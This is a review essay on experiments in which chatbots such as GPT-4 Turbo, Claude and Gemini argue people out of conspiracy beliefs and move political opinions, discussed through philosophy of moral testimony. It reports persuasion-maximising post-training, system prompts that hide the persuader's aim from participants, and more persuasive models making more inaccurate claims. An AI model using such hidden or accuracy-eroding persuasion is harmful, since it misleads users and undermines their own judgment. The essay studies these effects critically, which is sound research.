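# AI Dialogues That Durably Change Beliefs: Is the Influence Earned or Imposed?

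## The worry about unearned beliefs, and why AI dialogue seems to answer it

In randomized experiments on AI persuasion since 2024, short text conversations with a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories and changed their political attitudes, and part of the change lasted for weeks or months. These experiments bear on an older philosophical question about whether a belief that someone adopts from another source is properly their own. If a chatbot gives its reasons, the belief might be the person's own. But the chatbot might also efficiently spread its own errors, or its operator's.

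In the experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Respondent #32 believed that aliens had appeared at a Miami shopping mall and that the media had passed the event off as a fight among juveniles. The respondent cited the huge police presence, which made no sense to them for an unarmed fight, and a video of what looked like a creature. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) printed the conversation. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, replied that police often respond in force to crowded places as a precaution, and that a figure on a video may be a costume, a reflection or a shadow. The respondent objected that a photo showed police around a figure, yet nobody was arrested, and asked why the place was so lit up. The chatbot answered that police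 use bright lights to see and that officers may have held someone briefly and let them go. "I think you are right," the respondent wrote. Their rating of the belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 78 to 12.

Is the new belief the respondent's own? They had offered evidence, read an answer to it, objected, and read an answer to the objection, which is roughly how people change their minds for reasons. The conclusion was also true. Police had come because at least 50 teenagers were shooting fireworks at people and looting stores, as Swann reported in *Aliens at a Miami mall* (2024), and the "alien" was a person walking with a shadow. But neither side had looked into the event. The model had no web access, so it could only guess at a plausible story from what police and videos are usually like. It also didn't correct the respondent's false premise that nobody had been arrested. The fight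 led to multiple arrests, according to NBC Philadelphia's *No aliens, UFOs, or ETs*, so the right answer to the objection was that police had arrested people.

A language model such as GPT-4 Turbo is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate a reply piece by piece. Whoever runs it can give it instructions before the conversation, called a system prompt, that the user does not see. In the 2024 experiments, the system prompt told the model to refute the participant's theory and included the theory, the participant's reasons for it and their rating. The researchers randomly assigned participants to either that conversation or a control group that talked with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a sizeable difference between them afterwards suggests that the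 conversation caused it. The control group was also needed because the researchers analyzed only people who started at 50 or above, and ratings selected for being high tend to fall somewhat when people are asked again, whatever happens in between.

The AI writes a one-sentence summary of each participant's focal belief, the particular claim they brought to the conversation. Participants rate this summary from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The wording can affect what a change in rating means. Respondent #32's summary mentioned the police response and the video as well as the aliens. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand raise the possibility that a lower rating of such a sentence means only that the person has given up those reasons while still believing the theory.

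### The debate on moral testimony

The worry about borrowed beliefs is sharpest in the debate on moral testimony, which means learning what is right or wrong by taking someone else's word for it. The philosopher Alison Hills argued against relying on it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realizes that eating it raises moral issues. She asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she could not say why.

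Eleanor lacks understanding, which Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for the conclusion, and can do the same in a similar case where the reasons differ a little. Hills compares this to know-how, which people acquire by practice and can rarely pick up from being told. Understanding lets a person judge new cases and do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, whereas Eleanor would be acting on her friend's word. Hills does not object to advice that a person weighs for themselves.

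Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, replaced the friend with an app called Google Morals, which answers any ethical question and which we may suppose is always right. Something still seems wrong with a person who simply defers to it. Howell agrees that such a person will often lack understanding but doubts that this is the whole problem. His character Urkel can derive and defend moral verdicts once he has starting points, but he has no moral intuitions of his own, so he gets the starting points from Google. Urkel seems deficient despite his understanding, which Howell explains by saying that his beliefs are cut off from the feelings, motives and intuitions that make up a moral character. The fault is in the agent, since deferring may well be the best such an agent can do.

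Howell's definition of deference matters even more for chatbots than his diagnosis. He defines deferring as forming *and sustaining* a belief on the basis that someone else believes it. By this definition, a person who asks for advice and comes to see the reason behind it has not deferred, because the advice prompted the belief but does not sustain it. Whether Respondent #32 deferred therefore depends on whether the belief afterwards rested on the point about police precautions or on the memory that an AI had said so.

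In *In defense of moral testimony*, Sliwa (2012) argues that the unease about moral testimony comes from badly chosen examples. In one of her more ordinary cases, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. The couple have a stake in the answer and the friend doesn't, so they do better to take the friend's word than to reflect further, which might only give their bias more influence. Where deference does look bad, Sliwa blames something other than the reliance on moral testimony. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child disturbs us because he needed to ask. Eleanor's mistake is to settle a controversial question by consulting one friend, when another, equally sensible friend would have told her the opposite. A collector who trusted a single expert about a disputed Monet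 would be making the same mistake, although that question isn't a moral one. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) concedes more to Hills, accepting that testimony yields knowledge at best and never understanding, but argues that this makes testimony less than ideal rather than bad.

Most of these examples involve a bare verdict, but a chatbot may supply paragraphs of argument, and philosophers disagree on what to call that. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, treat passing on reasons as a kind of testimony. They report an objection from Tobias Steinig, who calls it argument when both sides give reasons and instruction when only one does. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, separates transmission, which gives second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding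 and Cooperative Testimony*, calls testimony cooperative when it relies significantly on the listener's own background beliefs, and argues that such testimony can produce understanding. Boyd's account points to how much of the thinking the listener does, which matters more than the label.

The debate about moral deference only partly carries over to AI dialogues. Hills and Howell object to deference about morals but have no general objection to taking someone's word on a matter of fact, such as whether aliens visited a mall. Their complaint therefore applies directly only to moral beliefs and the moral part of political ones. Sliwa's point about controversy applies to factual beliefs too. Eleanor's answer depended on which friend she happened to ask, and a chatbot's answer may similarly depend on who wrote its system prompt.

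### Rational persuasion, deference and manipulation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines rational persuasion as influencing people with honest and rational arguments so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that the persuader's goals must be transparent and that the attempt succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. Rational persuasion therefore differs from deference in Howell's sense, which requires no argument.

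The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), it often works by hiding the influencer's intentions, or by exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses so that the person never deliberates. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) groups lies and pressure together with arguments that are technically true but misleading. Psychologists call this last technique paltering, and it is hard to detect because each statement would pass a fact-check. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins, and some philosophers hold that even rational persuasion can be disrespectful.

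A rougher division is enough for judging experiments. Influence is earned when it works by giving a person relevant reasons they can weigh and reject. It is imposed when it works by deference, pressure, concealment or misleading selection of evidence. A belief is unearned when someone holds it because a source holds it or pressed it on them, without understanding the reasons for it. Unearned beliefs can still be true and sensible to hold, like most of what most people believe about medicine.

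### Four tests

A transcript alone rarely shows whether an AI's influence was earned or imposed. Respondent #32 may have said "I think you are right" because they followed the argument or because the AI's confident tone impressed them. Experiments can tell us more if researchers ask four questions about the evidence.

One test, the reasons test, is whether the content of the arguments causes the change. There are serious alternative explanations to rule out. Costello and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that people may defer to an AI because they think it is neutral and well informed. People may also be responding to the conversation itself, which is personal, warm and free of judgment. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one ingredient at a time, for instance by removing the facts but keeping the friendliness.

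An influence can pass the reasons test and still lead people astray, as when a good barrister argues a bad case. The truth test is therefore whether the change in belief depends on the claim being true. The obvious experiment is to give the same model the opposite instruction and compare the results. If the model moves people as far toward false claims as toward true ones, it may still be persuading them through reasons, but its success is no evidence that their new beliefs are true.

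The grasp test, adapted from Hills's list of abilities, is whether the person can explain, defend and extend the view alone. If Respondent #32 comes across another clip next month, with a different crowd and different lights, and can work out for themselves why it is poor evidence of aliens, they have something like understanding. The belief scale does not measure this, however long the rating stays low, because people can keep believing a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it.

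Openness, the last of the four, is whether the person knows what the speaker is trying to do and that the speaker may have left facts out. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers told participants they would be talking with a neutral AI, but used the system prompt to instruct the model to persuade them. A line of text could disclose that aim. Omission is harder to deal with, because a careful listener can check every fact they are given and still never hear the one that would have changed their mind.

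### Two readings of the experiments

On the optimistic reading, conspiracy believers had seemed unmoved by evidence because nobody had given them the right evidence. Each believer has their own reasons, and no human expert knows enough to answer all of them, but a language model can come much closer. In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary that *Science* published with the 2024 experiments, Bonnefon and Bago (2024) took the results to show that sufficiently compelling evidence can counter even deeply entrenched views. The influence also looks earned, because participants choose what to discuss by stating their evidence, get an answer to that evidence, and remain free to object or keep their belief. Costello and colleagues add that a lasting change suggests people took the arguments in, since psychologists expect a change that comes from weighing arguments to outlast one that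 comes from superficial cues. Walsh, in *MIT study*, quotes Rand's hope that AI might become "part of the solution instead of the problem". If this reading is right, the chatbot is much more like the adviser Hills approves of than like Google Morals.

A pessimist can accept nearly all of that and still object to the premises. Respondent #32 could judge whether routine caution would explain a street full of police cars, but had to take the chatbot's word that police really behave that way. Neither Howell nor Hills would object to relying on someone else's facts as such, but both assume a trustworthy source. So much depends on whether the AI's facts are accurate and fairly chosen, which is what a listener is least able to check from inside the conversation. Careful reasoning gives little protection when someone else chooses the facts. Without guardrails, Costello and colleagues wrote, such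 models might also talk people into dubious beliefs, and a model that is free to invent its facts may have the more compelling arguments.

The optimist's best reply is that true claims have an advantage in argument. More real evidence supports them, and a person who keeps pushing back should find the flaws in a bad case sooner than in a good one. Whether this advantage is large enough to matter is an empirical question. Costello and colleagues singled it out in 2024 as an especially important question that their experiments had left open.

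## Randomized trials against conspiracy beliefs

Whether true claims have an advantage in argument matters only if the conversations change beliefs. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the pair of experiments from 2024, whose data the researchers have since had to correct. Researchers have also tried the method on antisemitic theories, on theories that appeared within days of a political shooting, and on the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Beliefs fell in all of these trials, but by amounts ranging from about 4 to 17 points out of 100. Only two of the trials measured the same belief again weeks later.

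### The 2024 experiments

Participants were American adults from a paid online survey panel. In Study 1, run in January 2024, they first rated 15 popular conspiracy theories. They then described a theory they found credible and the evidence or events that had led them to it. Finally, they rated the AI's one-sentence summary. The researchers excluded people who rated the summary below 50, people who did not describe a genuine conspiracy theory, and people whose view the AI had summarized wrongly.

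The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of the rest to a debunking dialogue and 40% to an unrelated conversation. The debunking dialogue opened with the participant's written evidence, so the model's first reply addressed it. The exchange lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's messages were often hundreds of words long, with headings and lists. Afterwards, everyone rated the same sentence again.

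Costello and colleagues reported that belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% confidence interval, 13.8 to 19.7). Relative to starting ratings, belief fell by about 21% in the debunking group and 1% in the control group. In the debunking group, 27.4% of people ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. So most people who talked with the debunking AI still leaned toward their theory at the end, though less firmly.

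Study 2 followed in February and March. It dropped the opening list of 15 theories, in case it had prompted people to report beliefs they barely held, and it blocked pasting to stop participants from copying in answers written by another chatbot. Belief fell by 12.3 points relative to the control group. In a supplementary run on Lucid, a survey panel with less attentive members, the fall was 11 points. These effects are large for this field. Divided by the spread of the ratings, the falls in the two main studies come to 1.15 and 0.79, whereas earlier interventions averaged about 0.16 on a similar measure. But many of those interventions had a different aim, such as making randomly chosen people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general.

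The conversations reduced belief in nearly every kind of theory, including those about fraud in the 2020 election (10.6 points) and COVID-19 (11.8 points). Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview. It fell more among people with more trust in AI and in institutions. This could be because they deferred to the AI, but it could also be because they weighed its arguments, which requires deciding whether to accept the facts in them. The estimated effects still centered on about 10 points among people with minimal trust in AI, so deference is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

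Only in Study 1 did the researchers ask participants to rate the belief again later, after 10 days, when 631 answered, and after two months, when 529 did. Average belief did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and either follow-up, which is the basis for the word "durably" in the paper's title. By two months about 32% of participants had dropped out, at nearly the same rate in both groups. In the debunking group, those who stayed had started with about the same beliefs as those who left. Even so, people who had gone back to their theory might have been less willing to answer the follow-up. Costello and colleagues checked for this by assuming that everyone missing had returned to their original rating, and still found a difference of 12.7 points. But their calculation treats only 14% of participants as missing, which is close to the dropout at 10 days and less than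 half the dropout at two months. The same assumption at two months would leave roughly 11 of the original 16.8 points.

Belief in theories that the conversations had not covered also fell a little. In the debunking group, average belief in the 15 popular theories, excluding the participant's own, dropped by 3 points and was still about 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. For theories that a participant had believed at the outset, the drop was 9.4 points, against 3.3 in the control group, which gives an idea of how far high ratings drift down by themselves. At two months the two groups still differed by 5.3 points. Participants may have learned to examine such claims more closely. They may also have become more reluctant to admit to such beliefs right after a debunking conversation, although that is less plausible two months later.

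After the debunking dialogue in Study 2, participants said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, perhaps because few had wanted to protest before the dialogue. The researchers had also planned to measure behavior by recording whether participants signed a petition against the theory. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the petitions, but many did not challenge the theory. Someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, might get a petition for more government transparency about aliens. Crowd workers rated 404 of the petitions, and only about half were judged by a majority of raters to oppose the theory at all, so the researchers dropped the measure.

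Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to check all 128 claims the AI made in example conversations from the 11 main kinds of theory, and the fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. That is a good record, though 128 claims are a small sample from more than a thousand conversations. Checking individual claims also cannot detect important omissions, such as the arrests that the model never mentioned to Respondent #32.

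About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall, and the difference from the other participants was statistically significant. This looks like early evidence on the truth test, but it comes from roughly two dozen people, and the confidence interval for the effect on them ranges from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the question properly by having models argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

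### Errors in the data, and attempts to repeat the result

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates, to the 2024 paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, writes that the paper's screening rules did not match those in the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. These problems made some of the reported values hard to reproduce. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors had told the journal about the problems a month earlier. They also sent a corrected analysis, which they said matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello said that none of the findings or conclusions would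 change.

On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After correct screening, 748 people remain in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2, down from 774 and 1,553. The primary analyses include the 2,044 of them who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, compared with the 2,190 given in the 2024 abstract. The archive's abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the fall lasted two months. Exact values from the 2024 analysis, such as the 16.8-point fall in Study 1, may shift slightly. As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published its own correction.

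These errors could not easily account for the main result, though they are embarrassing for a paper that had won a major prize four months before the notice. The correction removed about 13% of the participants in Study 2. If the remaining records are sound, those people could account for the whole 12-point effect only if the debunking and control groups among them had differed by about 90 points, nearly the full length of the scale. The first assurance that nothing important had changed came from the authors, but they have released the complete data and code, so others can check the new numbers.

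Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. This is encouraging, but Retraction Watch does not report the experiments' sample sizes or effects.

*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined visitors to a public website where anyone can argue with the debunking AI. Of those in the analysis, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not move and 17% became more certain. The most common pattern was to start and end at 100. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change the conversation caused, though Dollman calls the study a replication. The visitors were also unusual, since 68% were Democrats or leaned that way, and more held a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third of those who finished withheld their data. One advantage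 over the 2024 experiments is that visitors knew what the AI was trying to do, because the website is called DebunkBot and invites people to find out whether they will change their minds.

Dollman also tried the bot, entering the claim that the health benefits of ketogenic diets go beyond eating fewer calories. Dollman rated the claim at only 55, but the model argued against it as though Dollman had been certain of something absurd. A bot instructed to lower ratings will push for a lower rating even when the current one is about right. Dollman would prefer a "CalibrationBot" that tries to bring people to the level of confidence the evidence supports.

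### Antisemitic theories

Many conspiracy theories are a kind of hobby, and people may not mind giving them up. Antisemitic theories are a harder case because they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a trial from January 2025 with 1,224 American adults who each endorsed at least one of six such theories. One of the six was that powerful Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. The researchers preregistered the trial, recording their design and main predictions in advance. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of an OpenAI model.

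One group had a debunking dialogue and another chatted with Claude about working from home. A third group had the same chat, then read a message saying, without counterarguments, that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the chat alone, and by 9.3 points more than after the chat and message. The message therefore lowered belief by about 4 points relative to the chat alone. The debunking dialogue had less effect on people with the most antisemitic views, but its average effect was much the same as in the 2024 experiments.

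A standard leaflet might fail here partly because its writer could hardly anticipate all the evidence participants gave for their beliefs. Among the 112 people who discussed the Great Replacement, a theory that blames Jewish groups for deliberately changing the makeup of the population, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person.

On average, participants' attitudes toward Jews did not change. Among the 266 who started with an unfavorable view, favorability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group, but a simple comparison of the groups a month later no longer showed a significant difference in favorability.

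About five weeks after the conversations, 896 of the 1,224 participants rated their original belief again. To estimate persistence, Rabb and colleagues compared each person's immediate change with their change at the follow-up, adjusting for where they had started. They got 0.49, on a scale where 1 means that all of the change lasted and 0 that none did. In the debunking group itself, average belief fell from 82 before the conversation to 67 right after it, then rose to 70 at the follow-up, so the group kept 80% of its fall. The two figures differ mostly because ratings in the control group had also drifted down by then. The lower figure is fairer, since some of the decline would have happened without any debunking. A simple comparison of the groups at the follow-up still showed a significant effect on belief. The effect therefore lasted for weeks but weakened, whereas Costello and colleagues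 had described theirs in 2024 as virtually undiminished.

### Theories about events still unfolding

A model can draw on decades of investigation to answer a claim about the Kennedy assassination, but it has much less evidence to use a week after a shooting, when investigators may not yet know the motive. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run 3 to 11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses cover 472 believers in the first experiment, which was not preregistered, and 1,042 in the preregistered second experiment. The models were two versions of Google's Gemini, and the conversations lasted at least five rounds. One comparison group had an unrelated chat about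 cats and dogs, and another read 15 fact-checked points about the event with links to news reports.

Belief fell by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points in the Kirk experiment relative to the unrelated chat, about half the usual effect. Relative to the fact sheet, it fell by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so most of the benefit did not come from seeing the known facts. In the Trump experiment, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than in earlier debunking dialogues. It more often urged people to wait for information, asked them what would change their minds, and recommended reliable sources. Participants' trust in the official explanation did not increase, which is reasonable because officials had explained very little.

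Moving a confident believer toward uncertainty is a sound result when nobody knows the answer. But the model had instructions to argue against a conspiracy whatever had happened, and some unfolding events may turn out to involve real ones. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that the debunking would then fail, at least where evidence of the real conspiracy is available. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before the killing. Only seven of those people were believers who otherwise qualified for the analysis, and leaving them out made no real difference to the immediate effects.

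In the follow-ups, the researchers asked about later events instead of the original belief. Two months after the first experiment, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, and 270 of the believers took a survey about it. Those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. In the larger follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the researchers surveyed 872 believers about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and the debunking group was no less inclined to suspect a conspiracy. The group's belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had come back. The larger, preregistered experiment deserves more weight, so it is doubtful that debunking one theory does much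 to protect people against the next.

### Election fraud

The smallest effects come from the trial with the most immediate political stakes. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election and had them talk with an AI before the 2024 election. Some had a debunking dialogue about their own claims. Others had one in which the AI also tried to appeal to their values without revealing that it knew what those values were. A third group talked with an AI that told them they were wrong but was instructed not to use counterevidence or reasoning. Only the second of the trial's two experiments included a control group that had an unrelated conversation.

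In that second experiment, the debunking dialogue lowered participants' confidence in their own claim by 4.4 points and their belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.6 points, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*. An AI that told participants they were wrong without giving arguments did not change their confidence in their own claim. It is less clear whether arguments mattered for the belief that fraud had changed the result. In the preregistered sample, the AI without arguments lowered that belief by 3.3 points and the debunking dialogue lowered it by 2.8. The two conditions also used different models, GPT-4o for the bare denial and GPT-4 Turbo for the debunking, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the arguments.

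In the abstract, Hopkins and colleagues say that the appeal to values also worked better than the unrelated conversation, but they tested that appeal only in the first experiment, which had no unrelated conversation as a control. They also say that the firmest deniers changed their beliefs the most, but the models in their supplement mostly show no significant link between the amount of change and how strongly people believed at the start. Participants did not become more confident that the votes in 2024 would be counted fairly. The supplement reports no later follow-up.

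The effect was much smaller than the 10.6 points that people with election-fraud theories moved in the 2024 experiments. The choice of topic may matter more than the use of Lucid, where participants pay less attention, since the supplementary run on Lucid in 2024 still produced an effect of 11 points. People in the 2024 experiments picked a theory to talk about, whereas the researchers in this study asked Republicans about the election, months before they would vote in the next one. Whatever the reason, 20% is a poor estimate of how much such a conversation would change a belief in a current partisan dispute.

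### Ratings, dropouts and politeness

All of these results are self-reported, and none of the trials observed whether people behaved differently afterwards. In two of the trials, some participants also rated a fixed statement of the theory that mentioned none of the reasons in the AI's summary, which helps show whether they had given up only those reasons. In Study 1 of the 2024 experiments, 303 people had named a theory closely resembling one of the 15 on the opening list, and their rating of the listed version fell by 12.0 points relative to the controls. The corresponding fall in the trial on antisemitic theories was 11.7 points, so in both trials people had come to believe the theory itself less.

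Dropouts can also make the AI look more persuasive than it was, if the people it annoyed left early. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking dialogue before the end, compared with 3 in the unrelated chat and none in the fact-sheet group. In the first election experiment, dropout among people using a chat window was 15% for the debunking dialogue and 7% for the bare denial. The usual remedy is to count everyone who left as unmoved, and the main effects in both experiments remained under this method. For the two assassination experiments, Costello and colleagues also calculated Lee bounds, which estimate the effect under the worst pattern of dropout. The method removes the most extreme cases from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same share. Under these bounds, all the significant effects in the Kirk experiment remained, but in the smaller Trump experiment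 the margin of error for the dialogue's advantage over the fact sheet included zero.

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted and gone along with it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Costello and colleagues reply that earlier studies found little sign of this in anonymous online experiments, and that participants would be unlikely to remember what was expected of them one or two months later. Rabb and colleagues argue that a demand effect cannot explain away their results, because the group that read the bare message also knew what the researchers thought of their belief but changed their minds much less.

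This is a good argument against the idea that people simply gave the answer they thought was wanted, but a weaker one against ordinary politeness. Someone who has spent eight minutes with a patient and courteous partner may feel rude for not changing their answer, while someone who has just read one line of disapproval has no such reason to give way. The bare denial in the election trial is a better comparison, because there the AI kept up a conversation too, and confidence in the participant's own claim did not fall. Politeness is also a weaker explanation when people rate the belief again weeks later with nobody arguing with them, as they did in Study 1 and in the trial on antisemitic theories. A few points of the immediate fall may well be politeness or compliance, but most of it is probably a change of mind, which Costello and colleagues trace mainly to the facts and arguments in *Just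 the Facts*. The effect does not seem to depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found it even when participants took the AI for a human.

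## Randomized trials on political attitudes

Most conspiracy theories are either true or false, so a fall in belief usually brings a person closer to the facts, but a policy attitude often has no correct answer to move toward. One British policy stance in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) is support for a flat tax rate, even if people on lower incomes would pay more. Two people could both be right about how much such a tax would raise and who would pay it, and still disagree about the policy because one cares more about a simple tax system and the other about the poor.

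In experiments on political attitudes, the researchers decide which way the AI argues, so a shift of 10 points is neither progress nor decline in itself. The truth test applies only to the AI's factual claims, which matter because some people may oppose a policy only because they overestimate its cost. Influence can also be earned where there is no correct answer, since people can weigh the case for a flat tax and reject it. But someone who favors the tax merely because an AI does is in much the same position as Hills's Eleanor, and Hills and Howell do object to that kind of deference on questions of value.

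### Seventy-seven thousand conversations partners

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest study, with three experiments covering 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with a model, and rated the statements again. The researchers chose a stance in advance and instructed the model to persuade participants of it. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

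Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, opinion moved by 9.4 points in the average condition, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the stance. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1.

Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025), had found little evidence that interaction or tailoring improved on a single generic message. The larger study is stronger evidence on whether conversation and messages differ in effect. But nine minutes of conversation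 contain far more text than a 200-word message, so part of the advantage may come from the extra material rather than the exchange.

### What made the models more persuasive

Post-training adjusts a model's behavior after its main training. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a post-training method designed purely for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In two open models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 points.

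The gain was largest for a small model, Llama 3.1-8B. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that its persuasive effect rose from roughly 6 to 9 points, consistent with their headline finding that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The small model then matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many open models of this kind can run on a laptop, where the safeguards that companies put on their own systems don't apply. For the companies' own models, which had already had extensive post-training, the reward model added only 0.6 points on average.

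Model size mattered less. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Giving the model information about the participant added just 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. But even the "non-personalized" conversations were partly tailored, because a chatbot can respond to what someone writes without a profile of them. The small gain is therefore compatible with the conspiracy trials, where the AI answered each person's own evidence.

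The instructions in the prompt made more difference. The researchers compared a basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", with prompts for particular strategies. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect by 27%, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two popular psychological strategies, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (listening sympathetically and sharing personal experiences), did worse than the basic prompt. Human canvassers may be better at these strategies than chatbots. Still, the result is encouraging on the reasons test, because a persuader that works best with evidence at least gives people something to evaluate.

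### Many facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density, to see what the more persuasive models had in common. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when prompted to provide information, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

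Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions in the study, and for 75% among models that AI companies had post-trained. These percentages describe differences between conditions, such as different pairings of model and prompt, not how much facts contributed to any particular person's change of mind. The researchers randomized the models and prompts but not the number of claims, so other features of fact-heavy conversations could explain part of the pattern. Whether many facts persuade by their quality or their number is a separate question, and Costello and colleagues found in *Just the Facts* that debunking worked about as well with a third fewer claims.

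The researchers then used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the share was lower where persuasion was stronger. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt and 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

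Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, post-training and personalization. Opinion would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. A listener would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five, so they would not necessarily learn less.

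The false claims do not seem to have made the AI persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but its persuasiveness did not increase significantly. Persuasion was also not linked to the number of inaccurate claims once they accounted for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation is that asking models for more facts pushes them beyond those they can get right. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally by choosing the most persuasive chatbot.

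### Voters in four elections and referendums

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, describes experiments by Lin and colleagues that the journal published in December 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot had instructions to stay respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

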